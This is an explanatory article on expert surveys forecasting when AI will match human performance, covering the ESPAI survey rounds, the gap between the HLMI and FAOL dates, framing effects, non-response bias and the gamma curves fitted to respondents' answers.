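# Expert forecasts of when AI will match human performance, and how the scenarios behind them are built

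## What a forecast of human-level AI states

Forecasts of human-level artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when machines will be able to do the work that people do. Researchers have gathered them since at least 1972, at first from computer scientists and lately also from economists and people with a record of accurate forecasting. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues knew of 19 such surveys when they wrote *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), and the surveys did not all define human-level AI in the same way.

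Forecast dates can lie decades apart even when the event sounds the same. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. The combined answers gave 2047 as the even-odds date for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so these look like two dates for the same event. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as an affordable system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. That date assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Some of the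 gap between such dates is real disagreement about AI, but a good deal of it comes from how the event is worded and from reducing probabilities spread over a century to a single year.

### A date is one point on a curve

A hypothetical respondent might give a milestone a 10% chance of happening by year 5, a 50% chance by year 20 and a 90% chance by year 50. These probabilities are cumulative, so each covers all the time up to that year. Subtracting each from the next shows that she assigns 40% to the fifteen years between year 5 and year 20, and another 40% to the thirty years after that. The remaining 10% covers anything later, including never.

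A forecaster whose median is year 20 gives a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives by then. If her 10th percentile is year 5 and her 90th is year 50, the 45 years between them are her 80% interval. Even if she judges her own uncertainty perfectly, there is a one in five chance that the event falls outside that interval.

Her median of year 20 means she sees a 50% chance that the event will happen by then, not that she expects it in that year. Survey researchers usually draw a smooth curve through three such points, most often a gamma distribution, which rises to a peak and then falls slowly. A gamma curve through her answers gives year 20 itself a probability of about 2%. Her most likely single year, or mode, is at the curve's peak, around year 9. Even that year has a probability of only about 3%, and the chance that the event will have happened by then is roughly one in five.

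Real forecasts have the same lopsided shape. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord examines a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord objects to shortening this to "4 years" because nearly everyone would hear "between 3 and 5 years". According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), several newspapers made a related mistake by comparing the most likely year in the group's earlier forecast with later figures based on medians, so part of the delay they reported was only a change of statistic.

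Another reason to collect a curve is that it has a value for every date, so scoring it penalizes small errors in timing only slightly. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who thinks an event likely by 7 July and sees it happen on 14 July. Scored on the single date, this forecast does badly, although most people would call it nearly right. However, the gamma curve always reaches 100% eventually, so it can't represent the view of some respondents that the event may never happen.

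### One task, one occupation, all tasks, the economy

Much confusion about dates comes from mixing up four kinds of event.

Some forecasts estimate when AI will be able to do a single task, such as folding laundry or building a payment-processing website. The main source of these estimates is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). The research group AI Impacts ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 among researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The 2023 round covered 39 tasks.

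Automating an occupation requires more than automating one of its tasks. A surgeon cuts and sutures, but also decides when not to operate and talks to patients, so a machine that sutures perfectly does only one of a surgeon's many tasks. ESPAI's respondents gave dates for four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher.

Some forecasts cover every task or occupation at once. ESPAI's term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Its other term, full automation of labor (FAOL), means that machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The dates for both depend on the hardest task or occupation. Suppose there were only ten tasks, and machines had a 90% chance of being able to do each one by a certain year, independently of the others.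 The chance that they could do all ten by then would be 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. In practice, progress on one task tends to go with progress on others, which would put the true figure somewhere between 35% and 90%. A respondent can still consistently expect machines to be able to do most tasks soon and all of them much later.

Surveys also differ on how much "everything" includes. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) also used the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), but defined it as a machine that matches or beats a typical person in most professions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the report on the first ESPAI round, deliberately made that definition more demanding. HLMI dates from different surveys may therefore refer to different events.

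Economic effects, such as growth, wages and the share of adults in work, are another separate matter. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, point out that any forecast of these is unavoidably a joint forecast of what AI will be able to do and how far it will spread through the economy. A forecaster who is right about AI's capabilities can still be wrong about growth by misjudging how far AI will spread.

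### Feasibility and adoption

Feasibility is whether AI could do a task; adoption is whether people use it for that task. ESPAI's instructions to respondents read, "Think feasibility, not adoption." A single task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it within a year if it chose to. For HLMI and FAOL, respondents also disregard work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

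Feasibility includes cost, since the machine has to be cheaper than the worker. Law, habit, trust and the difficulty of fitting a new system into an old firm affect adoption instead. Karger and colleagues made much the same distinction when they gave forecasters three descriptions of AI in 2030. They asked forecasters to judge capabilities, counted a capability as achieved only if an AI system could match humans on price and reliability, and warned that regulation, social norms or integration problems could hold back real use.

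A median date for HLMI or FAOL is not a forecast of when people will lose their jobs, because AI's economic effects may lag far behind its capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), which summarizes the same survey, reports that some economists expected growth near its usual trend despite much better AI. They noted that electrification, cars and personal computers each took decades to noticeably raise productivity.

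A feasibility forecast is also hard to check, because it can come true without visible evidence. Anyone can count robot taxis on the road, but whether a leading laboratory could have automated some clerical task last year, if it had chosen to, is a matter of opinion.

### Conditional forecasts and fast takeoff

An unconditional forecast reflects everything its author believes, including how likely each course of events is. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome assuming that a stated event or scenario occurs.

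An unconditional forecast is a weighted average of conditional ones. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance that AI systems able to do most AI research will arrive by 2030. She thinks the chance of a great economic upheaval is 40% if they arrive and 4% if they don't. Her unconditional probability of upheaval is then 0.25 × 40% plus 0.75 × 4%, or 13%. A colleague who accepts both conditional figures but thinks the AI systems are 75% likely gets 31%. Their forecasts differ only because they disagree about how likely the AI systems are, which a reader couldn't tell from the 13% and 31% alone.

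METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models' abilities, used this method in a small pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts and ten practised forecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would speed up threefold before 2029. The practised forecasters' median was 8%. It rose to 18% when they assumed there were AI systems that outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects. The 18% does not measure how likely such systems are.

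Interest in a speed-up goes back to the idea of a fast takeoff, a short period in which AI progress speeds up greatly, usually because AI does the work of AI research. Each generation of systems would then design the next one sooner, and years of progress at the present rate might fit into months. Writers disagree about how short the period must be. AI Impacts records that the philosopher Nick Bostrom reserved "fast" for minutes to days and used "moderate" for months or years. The AI researcher Paul Christiano instead proposed a test based on world output, under which a takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff in this sense would be an economic upheaval.

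Forecasters' dates also depend on whether they expect a takeoff. Those who do may expect all other work to be automated within a year or two of AI research, while those who don't may expect the occupations hardest to automate to take generations longer.

### Superforecasters

The experienced forecasters in METR's pilot were superforecasters, people with a verified record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The term comes from contests that the US intelligence community sponsored, in which university teams estimated the probabilities of geopolitical events. The organisers graded forecasts by the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and the lowest average score wins.

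The Good Judgment Project won its forecasting tournament each year by a wide margin, partly by putting its best forecasters together in elite teams, according to Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that, over two consecutive years and hundreds of questions, these forecasters did not slip back towards the average as lucky forecasters should. METR calls people superforecasters if they finished in the top 2% in one of the tournament's years, or achieved high accuracy on the public platform Good Judgment Open.

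That is good evidence of skill on questions that closed during the contest, but no one has a comparable record on questions that take thirty years to settle. AI researchers know the technology, but, as Grace and colleagues say of their 2023 respondents, their expertise is in AI research, not forecasting. Several of the newer surveys include both groups for this reason.

### Surveys before 2022

The oldest known poll is Donald Michie's 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists. According to AI Impacts' tabulation, their median answer was fifty years, or 2022. Three later surveys shaped the current ones, but their forecast dates are now outdated because all three came before ChatGPT.

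| Survey | Who answered | What machines must be able to do | Even-odds date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 respondents from four groups | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 authors from two machine-learning conferences | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 289 authors from the same two conferences | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 |

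The 2040 date partly reflects its easier definition and who replied. Of the 170 responses, 72 came from people at conferences on artificial general intelligence, a group committed to building it, and their median was 2040. The medians of the other three groups lay between 2048 and 2050. The choice of statistic matters even more here, because respondents could pick any year up to 5000. Müller and Bostrom report a mean of 2081 for the same question. They also left out anyone who ticked "never", as 16.5% did when asked for the year of 90% probability.

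The 2016 and 2019 results are harder to interpret. The 2019 definition was easier to meet than the 2016 one, which should have led to an earlier date, other things being equal, but the date hardly moved. Perhaps respondents had a general idea of human-level AI in mind and paid little attention to the wording. Or perhaps researchers had grown more cautious over those three years, and the easier definition hid the change. Zhang and colleagues also asked people from the 2016 survey to forecast again using the original definition. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the combined date was fourteen years later than before. This favours the second explanation, but with so few people the shift was not statistically significant.

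## The survey of AI researchers and its dates for single tasks

The value of ESPAI's dates for single tasks depends on who gave them and exactly what the questions meant. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues listed about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found e-mail addresses for 20,066 of them. About 1,600 addresses no longer worked, and 2,778 of the remaining 18,459 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. The 2022 round covered only NeurIPS and ICML. It went to a random half of the researchers who had published there, and 738 took part.

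Inviting everyone on such a list keeps the organisers from choosing experts whose views they already know. But the survey gives a doctoral student with one paper the same weight as the head of a laboratory, and it leaves out researchers who stopped publishing when they joined a company.

### Recruiting and questioning the respondents

According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team first tested whether payment would raise the response rate. They put the addresses in random order, offered payment to the first 1,003 people and offered the next 1,003 nothing. The paid group replied at a clearly higher rate, so the team eventually offered everyone $50 for the survey, which took a median of about 16 minutes. Payment may also make the sample less skewed toward people with strong views about AI, who might answer for nothing while others need an incentive.

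The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that recipients' opinions would have less influence on whether they replied. But the e-mails linked to earlier rounds of the survey and named some of the organisers, whom some researchers would recognise.

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 reply to critics by Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, describes how the team tested its questions. Test respondents took the survey while saying aloud what they thought each question meant and how they were reaching an answer. Most questions have hardly changed since 2016, which makes the rounds comparable but also preserves errors from earlier rounds. For instance, the HLMI question still asks some respondents about the next 40 years, while the other questions say 50.

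To keep the survey short, each respondent got only four of the 39 tasks, chosen at random, and each task received around 250 usable answers. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The published dates combine both sets of answers. Because the tasks were assigned at random, the people behind each date should resemble the respondents as a whole. But they weren't chosen for their expertise in that task, so an expert on theorem proving may have had to estimate when robots will fold laundry.

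### What counts as feasible

ESPAI counts a task as feasible when one of the "best resourced labs" could, if it chose, build a system for it within a year. The definition sets no limit on cost, so a system that costs more than a human worker still counts, whereas the questions about occupations require machines to be cheaper. It also sets no minimum success rate, and respondents might disagree about whether a system that patches a security flaw on one attempt in ten qualifies. Because each task can have its own system, even perfect dates for all 39 tasks wouldn't show when a single AI could do them all. A task can also become feasible a year before any machine does it, since the lab has up to a year to build the system.

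Some tasks may never be publicly demonstrated, such as beating the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played. The questionnaire, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), notes that DeepMind's AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while the champion Lee Sedol had probably played 50,000. A laboratory would gain little by building a Go program that learns from so few games, and the definition doesn't require anyone to build one.

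A different problem arises with tasks that AI could arguably already do. The form had boxes for years or percentages but none for "already feasible", and Grace and colleagues kept every task from 2016 whether or not they thought AI had since achieved it. A date only a year or two after the survey may therefore average the views of people who thought AI could already do the task and people who thought it was far off.

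### Dates for software, writing, research and physical work

In October 2023, the combined forecasts gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. The preprint by Grace and colleagues gives the expected wait for the remaining six in its text, and a chart shows the other 33. The table lists these dates with the change since 2022. The change figures are averages that exclude the most extreme answers and use only respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, so they may not match the shift in the combined date.

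| Kind of work | Task | Even-odds date, 2023 round | Change since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Write simple Python code | By 2028 | 2.5 years nearer |
| Software | Build a website that takes payments | By 2028 | New task |
| Software | Fine-tune a language model | By 2028 | New task |
| Software | Find and patch a security flaw | By 2033 | New task |
| Software | Replicate a machine-learning paper | 2035 | New task |
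| Writing and music | Write a good school history essay | By 2028 | 1.2 years nearer |
| Writing and music | Imitate a particular artist in a new song | By 2028 | 2.4 years nearer |
| Writing and music | Compose a US Top 40 song | By 2033 | 2.6 years nearer |
| Writing and music | Write a best-selling novel or story | By 2033 | 6.1 years nearer |
| Research | Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 2035 | 3.5 years further off |
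| Research | Carry out a machine-learning study and write the paper | 2042 | New task |
| Research | Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2045 | Almost none |
| Research | Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics | 2050 | New task |
| Physical | Fold laundry | By 2033 | 0.7 years nearer |
| Physical | Assemble any LEGO set | By 2033 | 0.4 years further off |
| Physical | Beat the fastest runners over 5 km | By 2033 | 3.5 years nearer |
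| Physical | Wire a new house | 2040 | New task |

Writing simple Python code has the earliest date of the 39 tasks. It is narrowly defined, as the system only has to write a program that sorts a list, given a specification of what counts as sorted and some examples. The four other software tasks are much larger, and the system must do them without further human input. A fine-tuned language model, one given extra training for some purpose, must score better on a benchmark chosen beforehand. The security flaw has to be in an open-source project with more than 100,000 users. A replication must meet the standards of the ML Reproducibility Challenge, an existing contest.

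The history essay, second on the chart, has to earn high grades and get past plagiarism detectors, which any school could check. The best-seller and the Top 40 song are harder to judge, because they only have to be "good enough" to reach the list, and real sales also depend on marketing and how well known the author or artist is. The imitation song is easier to judge, because the test is whether experienced listeners can tell it from a new song by, say, Taylor Swift.

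Five of the six tasks with dates more than ten years off are research or the replication of research. In mathematics, the respondents expected AI to solve set problems well before it could find new results. They gave AI even odds of matching the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for university students, by 2033. The date for routinely producing publishable theorems, including both the theorems and their proofs, was 2045. The 2050 task requires AI to solve only one problem from a list such as the Millennium Prize problems, but without human help.

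Respondents expected robots to master some physical tasks sooner than others. They gave even odds that within ten years a robot could fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee, and the same odds for building any LEGO set with hardware not specialised for the job. They expected wiring a house to take the longest, with the robot given a one-sentence instruction and the information about the house that a human electrician would get.

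### Four occupations

On the 2023 chart, the jobs of retail salesperson and truck driver reach a 50% chance of being automatable in the mid-2030s. Surgeon and AI researcher reach it after 2050, with AI researcher the last of the four. Both dates are later than 2047, the survey's date for machines that can do every task.

The combined dates for all four occupations were earlier in 2023 than in 2022. The date for AI researcher changed the most. Among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, its 50% date came about 22 years nearer, with an uncertainty range of 9 to 35 years. The date for surgeon came about six years nearer and the date for retail salesperson three and a half, while the date for truck driver hardly changed. AI researcher was the only one of the four with an earlier date than in the 2016 survey.

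In the respondents' own field, the dates for a task and a job are far apart. They gave AI even odds by 2042 of taking a one-sentence research question, doing the study and writing a paper fit for a leading conference, yet they expected the job of AI researcher to last beyond 2050. These forecasts are consistent, because researchers also choose the questions, train students and raise money. But respondents may also overrate the difficulty of their own work, and the survey can't show whether their answers reflect inside knowledge or professional pride. When Grace and colleagues asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computer and mathematical jobs, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77 and healthcare with 56.

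### Why dates moved earlier after 2022 but later after 2016

Between 2022 and 2023 the combined date moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks that were in both rounds and later for the other 11. The average shift was one year. ChatGPT came out between the two rounds, and the details fit the idea that it changed people's minds. In the half of the sample that gave years for fixed probabilities, seven tasks show a statistically significant change, all of them towards the present. Five of the seven involve language:

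- writing a best-seller;
- answering questions that have no settled answer;
- answering open-ended questions with the help of the web;
- transcribing speech in a noisy place;
- translating speech in a new language after learning from subtitled films.

In 32 tests, one or two such results would be likely by chance, but seven would not. Forecasts of when AI will beat the best players of the video game StarCraft II barely changed.

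In the 2023 survey, authors from the two original conferences and authors from the four added venues gave dates within seven months of each other on 30 of the 32 tasks, so the wider sample doesn't explain the change.

Grace and colleagues also compare 18 tasks with the 2016 survey, however, and the forecast dates for 15 of them had moved later, while only three had moved earlier. A later date need not mean a longer wait. If respondents in 2016 thought a task was ten years away (2026) and respondents in 2023 thought it was five years away (2028), the date slipped by two years although the wait halved. Slips like this suggest that AI had progressed on those tasks more slowly than the 2016 respondents expected, and the new optimism of 2023 did not make up for it.

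### The researchers who did not reply

About 85% of the people with working addresses did not respond to the 2023 survey. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a post about the results, argued that many AI researchers aren't much concerned about risks from AI, may have ignored the survey for that reason, and would have answered differently. This objection applies mainly to the survey's questions about catastrophe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, suggests that surveys like this may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can do. This concern is more relevant to the dates, which would be too early if it is correct.

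Grace's reply of October 2025 deals separately with people who skip questions and people who never start. Skipping can't matter much, because on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and 95% of respondents reached the end. Critics may have thought skipping mattered more because few people answered some questions, but those questions were randomly assigned to only some of the respondents.

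Bias from people who never start the survey is harder to rule out. Grace points out that most of them had seen only the vague invitation. In 2022 she sent it with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI, and the response rate stayed at 8–9% before reminders. Only about 10% of respondents in 2023 said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had given the subject little or no thought, the median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as for all respondents. This is good evidence that the 5% figure is not due to people who were already deeply worried about AI, but the *FAQ* has no such check for the dates.

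Grace and colleagues compared public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. People working in industry were only 61% as common among those who replied. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and people in Asia 84% as likely. Of these traits, only an Asian background is clearly associated with different dates. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the rest, and they made up about 39% of the people who answered the HLMI question and whose region is known. Equal response rates would raise their share to 46%, which would bring the combined date forward by less than a year.

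So the differences that show up in public records have little effect on the dates. Those records don't capture opinions, though, and because 85% of the invited researchers didn't reply, nobody can put a useful upper limit on the error that differences of opinion might cause. Grace accepts that some bias probably remains. She suggests paying some people much more than $50 and seeing whether the extra replies change the results, which would be a more direct test than any the team has reported. In 2024 the team also asked people who declined the survey why they had done so. Only 12 answered, and two of them cited dislike of the likely consequences of such research as one reason.

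Grace also defends ESPAI's 15% response rate. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median of 26%, but only about 10% would be expected for a survey with more than 20,000 invitations. She compares ESPAI with a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had 53% more respondents but a response rate of 4%. She says its report mentions no effort to reduce or measure non-response bias, the criteria for choosing whom to invite were unclear, and the analysis apparently left out 20% of the completed surveys. Grace is comparing her own survey with a rival's, but the gap in response rates is clear. ESPAI is the better survey on this point, though its higher response rate doesn't show that the researchers who responded hold the same views as those who didn't.

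### Experts in AI, not in forecasting

Even a representative sample could be wrong about the future. About 200 of some 2,750 respondents had trouble with the format and gave probabilities that fell as the deadline moved later, which is impossible for an event that only has to happen once. The team removed those answers. Respondents with more citations or more years in the field did not give clearly different dates for HLMI, but these comparisons had only about 35 to 65 people in each group.

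Grace and colleagues say that the answers to many questions differ too much for most respondents to be close to the truth. An average of many poor guesses can still be fairly accurate if some are too early and others too late. But averaging can't correct an error that most researchers share, such as expecting a new method to take longer to work than it does. The forecast dates moved later after 2016 and earlier after 2022, which suggests that respondents do change their minds together.

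Grace lists inconsistent and unreliable predictions first among the survey's weaknesses and calls the forecasts rough estimates. She defends the survey by arguing that any policy on AI relies on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guess. That is a good reason to run the survey, but it doesn't make the date for any one task more reliable. The dates are most useful for showing which tasks researchers expected AI to manage soon and which they expected much later.

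### The 2024 round

The team gathered the answers for the fourth round in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article, reports that invitations went to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at the same six venues. The team received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, down from 15% the year before. It then removed the 23% of replies that came from people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. That share is slightly larger than the one Grace had criticised O'Donovan and colleagues for leaving out, but here the reason for the exclusion is clear.

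The date by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2047 to 2042. That date was 45 years away in the first round, in 2016, and 18 years away by the end of 2024. Respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power also doubled, from 5% in 2023 to 10%.

Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey draws its names. If these researchers expect faster progress than others do, a representative sample would give a date earlier than 2042. The results were also 21 months old when they were published, so they can't reflect AI progress in 2025 or 2026. The date for FAOL also moved earlier, from 2116 to 2098, but it is still 56 years after the date for HLMI.

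## How one survey yields both 2047 and 2116

ESPAI's dates of 2047 and 2116 both come from its 2023 round, in which the team randomly assigned respondents to one of two questions about when AI will outperform people at everything. The two groups should therefore hold much the same views. The team received 1,714 usable answers about HLMI, which covers every task, and 774 about FAOL, which covers every occupation. In each of the first three rounds, Grace and colleagues found that the dates for a 50% chance of HLMI and of FAOL were more than sixty years apart.

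| Round | Even-odds date, HLMI | Even-odds date, FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Some published figures differ slightly. An appendix to the 2023 paper has 2138 instead of 2136, and AI Impacts gave 2059 for HLMI in its summary of the 2022 round.

The FAOL date has also changed more between surveys. It moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Small samples are part of the reason, since only 97 people answered the question in 2016 and 202 in 2022. But even in 2023, forecasts by authors from the two original conferences and authors from the four added venues differed by more than six years on FAOL, compared with three months on HLMI.

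The dates for the two questions are much closer at the 10% level. In 2023 the combined answers gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037, a gap of 10 years, compared with 69 years at the 50% level.

### Why the dates should be close

If an occupation is made of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. A former AI Impacts employee reports in *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* that Grace meant "task" to be broad enough to include a whole occupation. HLMI would then cover every occupation plus any task that is nobody's job, so it couldn't come before FAOL. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* makes the same point about the first round.

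Going by the exact wording, FAOL should come before HLMI, which makes the gap even stranger. HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and FAOL when, "for any occupation, machines could be built to carry out the task" on the same terms. The FAOL definition refers to an occupation as "the task", and it requires only that the machines could be built, while HLMI requires machines that can already do the work.

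Peter (2017) noted in a blog post about the first round, *Do AI Experts Exist?*, that the answers imply a 75-year period in which machines do every task better and more cheaply than people but still cannot take over every occupation. He supposed that some occupations might consist mostly of having status. But respondents were told in both questions to ignore any advantage that comes from being human, which should rule such cases out.

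An occupation can remain after some of its tasks are automated. Epoch AI's *Challenges in predicting AI automation* gives secretaries and software engineers as examples. Under HLMI, though, no task would still need a person.

### Possible explanations for the gap

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap. According to Portfolio, they still had no clear answer when they published the 2024 results, though they thought the different definitions and question formats might contribute.

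One difference is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Researchers who expect a war or another catastrophe to halt AI research could consistently give FAOL a much later date, but they would have to be very pessimistic. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data for AI Impacts, tabulates the raw answers. Among people who gave probabilities, the median was a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years and a 10% chance of FAOL within 50. Someone who held both views and regarded HLMI and FAOL as the same event could give science at most a 20% chance of avoiding a major disruption over those 50 years, because a 20% chance of no disruption and a 50% chance of HLMI without one already give a 10% chance of FAOL.

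The former AI Impacts employee doubts that respondents had any such disaster in mind. Catastrophic climate change, nuclear war or a pandemic much worse than COVID is not particularly likely in such a short time, and most people probably didn't read the wording closely enough for the clause to matter.

Respondents may have thought about feasibility for HLMI and adoption for FAOL, but their dates for single occupations count against this. "Full automation of labor" does sound like something that happens to an economy, and the AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire asked how likely it was that this "will happen" within 10, 20 or 50 years. On this reading, employers would go on hiring people for half a century after machines could do every job better and for less. However, the same definition of a fully automatable occupation applied to truck drivers and retail salespeople, and the 2023 respondents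 gave each job an even chance of being fully automatable by the mid-2030s. People who were thinking of adoption would presumably have chosen later dates for those jobs too.

A more promising explanation is how respondents understood the word "task", and the former employee's best guess is that the gap has something to do with this. Respondents may have taken it to mean mental work only, while an occupation obviously includes the physical part. Grace and colleagues considered this possible in their January 2024 preprint, based on their experience of testing the questions. Only four of the survey's 39 example tasks need a robot body, and someone who gets four of the 39 at random has a 64% chance of seeing none of those. But to explain the whole gap this way, researchers would have to expect robotics to lag more than 50 years behind the rest of AI, even with AI's help. Respondents may also think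 of a task as narrow and well specified, whereas many jobs include vague responsibilities that nobody could list.

The order of the questions probably matters as well. Before they reached FAOL, respondents gave dates for the four named occupations, then thought of an existing occupation likely to be among the last to go and gave a date for that. The raw medians from 2016 suggest how much this could affect the answer:

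| Milestone, 2016 round | Years to a 10% chance | Years to a 50% chance | Years to a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researcher | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| Occupation named as among the last | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| FAOL | 50 | 90 | 200 |
| HLMI | 15 | 40 | 100 |

The FAOL row almost repeats the row above it because respondents had just picked the hardest job they could think of and put a date on it, which nearly answers the FAOL question. The HLMI question didn't have respondents look for the hardest task first. The former employee says that those respondents had first seen four of the 39 example tasks, most of which had early dates, and may have taken them as typical. In 2023 the combined date for HLMI was three years earlier than the date for one of those examples, solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, although most people who answered the HLMI question hadn't seen that example.

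A commenter on the former employee's post suspects instead that respondents put FAOL far off because full automation would hand management and politics to machines, and they resist the thought of an AI takeover. But the phrase "every task" in the HLMI definition covers management and politics at least as plainly, and respondents did not put HLMI far off.

To test some of this, the former employee suggests asking the same people both questions and checking whether those who saw harder example tasks gave later dates for HLMI. The second check wouldn't need a new survey, since the anonymised answers are public.

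### Asking for a year or for a probability

The dates also depend on whether respondents supply the years, as in the fixed-probabilities framing, or the probabilities, as in the fixed-years framing. Adamczewski's tables contain these median answers for 2023, before any curve fitting:

| Question | Median answers from people who gave years | Median answers from people who gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
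| HLMI | 10% by 5 years, 50% by 20, 90% by 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| FAOL | 10% by 40 years, 50% by 70, 90% by 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

Respondents who were asked for years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. Those who were asked for probabilities gave it a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40. After fitting curves to the answers, Grace and colleagues put the 50% point at 17 years (2040) for the first group and 34 years (2057) for the second. The published date of 2047 is a mixture of the two.

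The same thing happened in 2016. The median respondent who gave years put a 50% chance on HLMI within 40 years, while the median respondent who gave probabilities put a 30% chance on it over the same period. AI Impacts also found the pattern for most of the tasks and occupations, and among people it questioned through the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk.

Adamczewski uses the job of retail salesperson to show how large the effect can be. The median respondent who gave probabilities in 2023 saw a 50% chance that machines could do this job by 2043. Among those who gave years, about 85% put the 50% chance at 2043 or earlier.

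The data don't show which framing comes closer to what researchers believe. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion undefined or unstable here, rather than say the experts disagree. The framing matters for comparisons with older surveys, which usually asked for years and so tended to get earlier dates. It doesn't undermine the shift between 2022 and 2023, because even the 34 years from the fixed-years half is shorter than the 37 years from both halves combined in 2022.

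The fixed-years framing stops at 50 years, and the median respondent gave FAOL only a 10% chance by then. Most respondents given this framing never said when they thought the chance would reach 50%, so their contribution to the 2116 date comes from extrapolating the fitted curve.

ESPAI also produced an indirect estimate of when AI will reach human level. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Assuming that progress would continue at the same rate, Grace and colleagues calculated that the median area would reach human level in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because an area such as speech recognition can reach human level long before machines can do everything, and nobody knows what share of areas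 would have to get there first.

### Fitting a curve to three answers

Respondents typed in numbers and never saw a curve. The analysts turned each person's three points into a curve of probability over time because the two framings produce different kinds of answer, which they could not otherwise combine. The curves also let them compare survey rounds, since "within 20 years" refers to a different calendar year in each round.

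Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. Its probability density at time *t* is proportional to t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ), where *k* sets the shape of the curve and *θ* stretches it along the time axis. With only those two numbers to adjust, the analysts can usually match two of a person's three answers exactly, but they will match the third only by chance.

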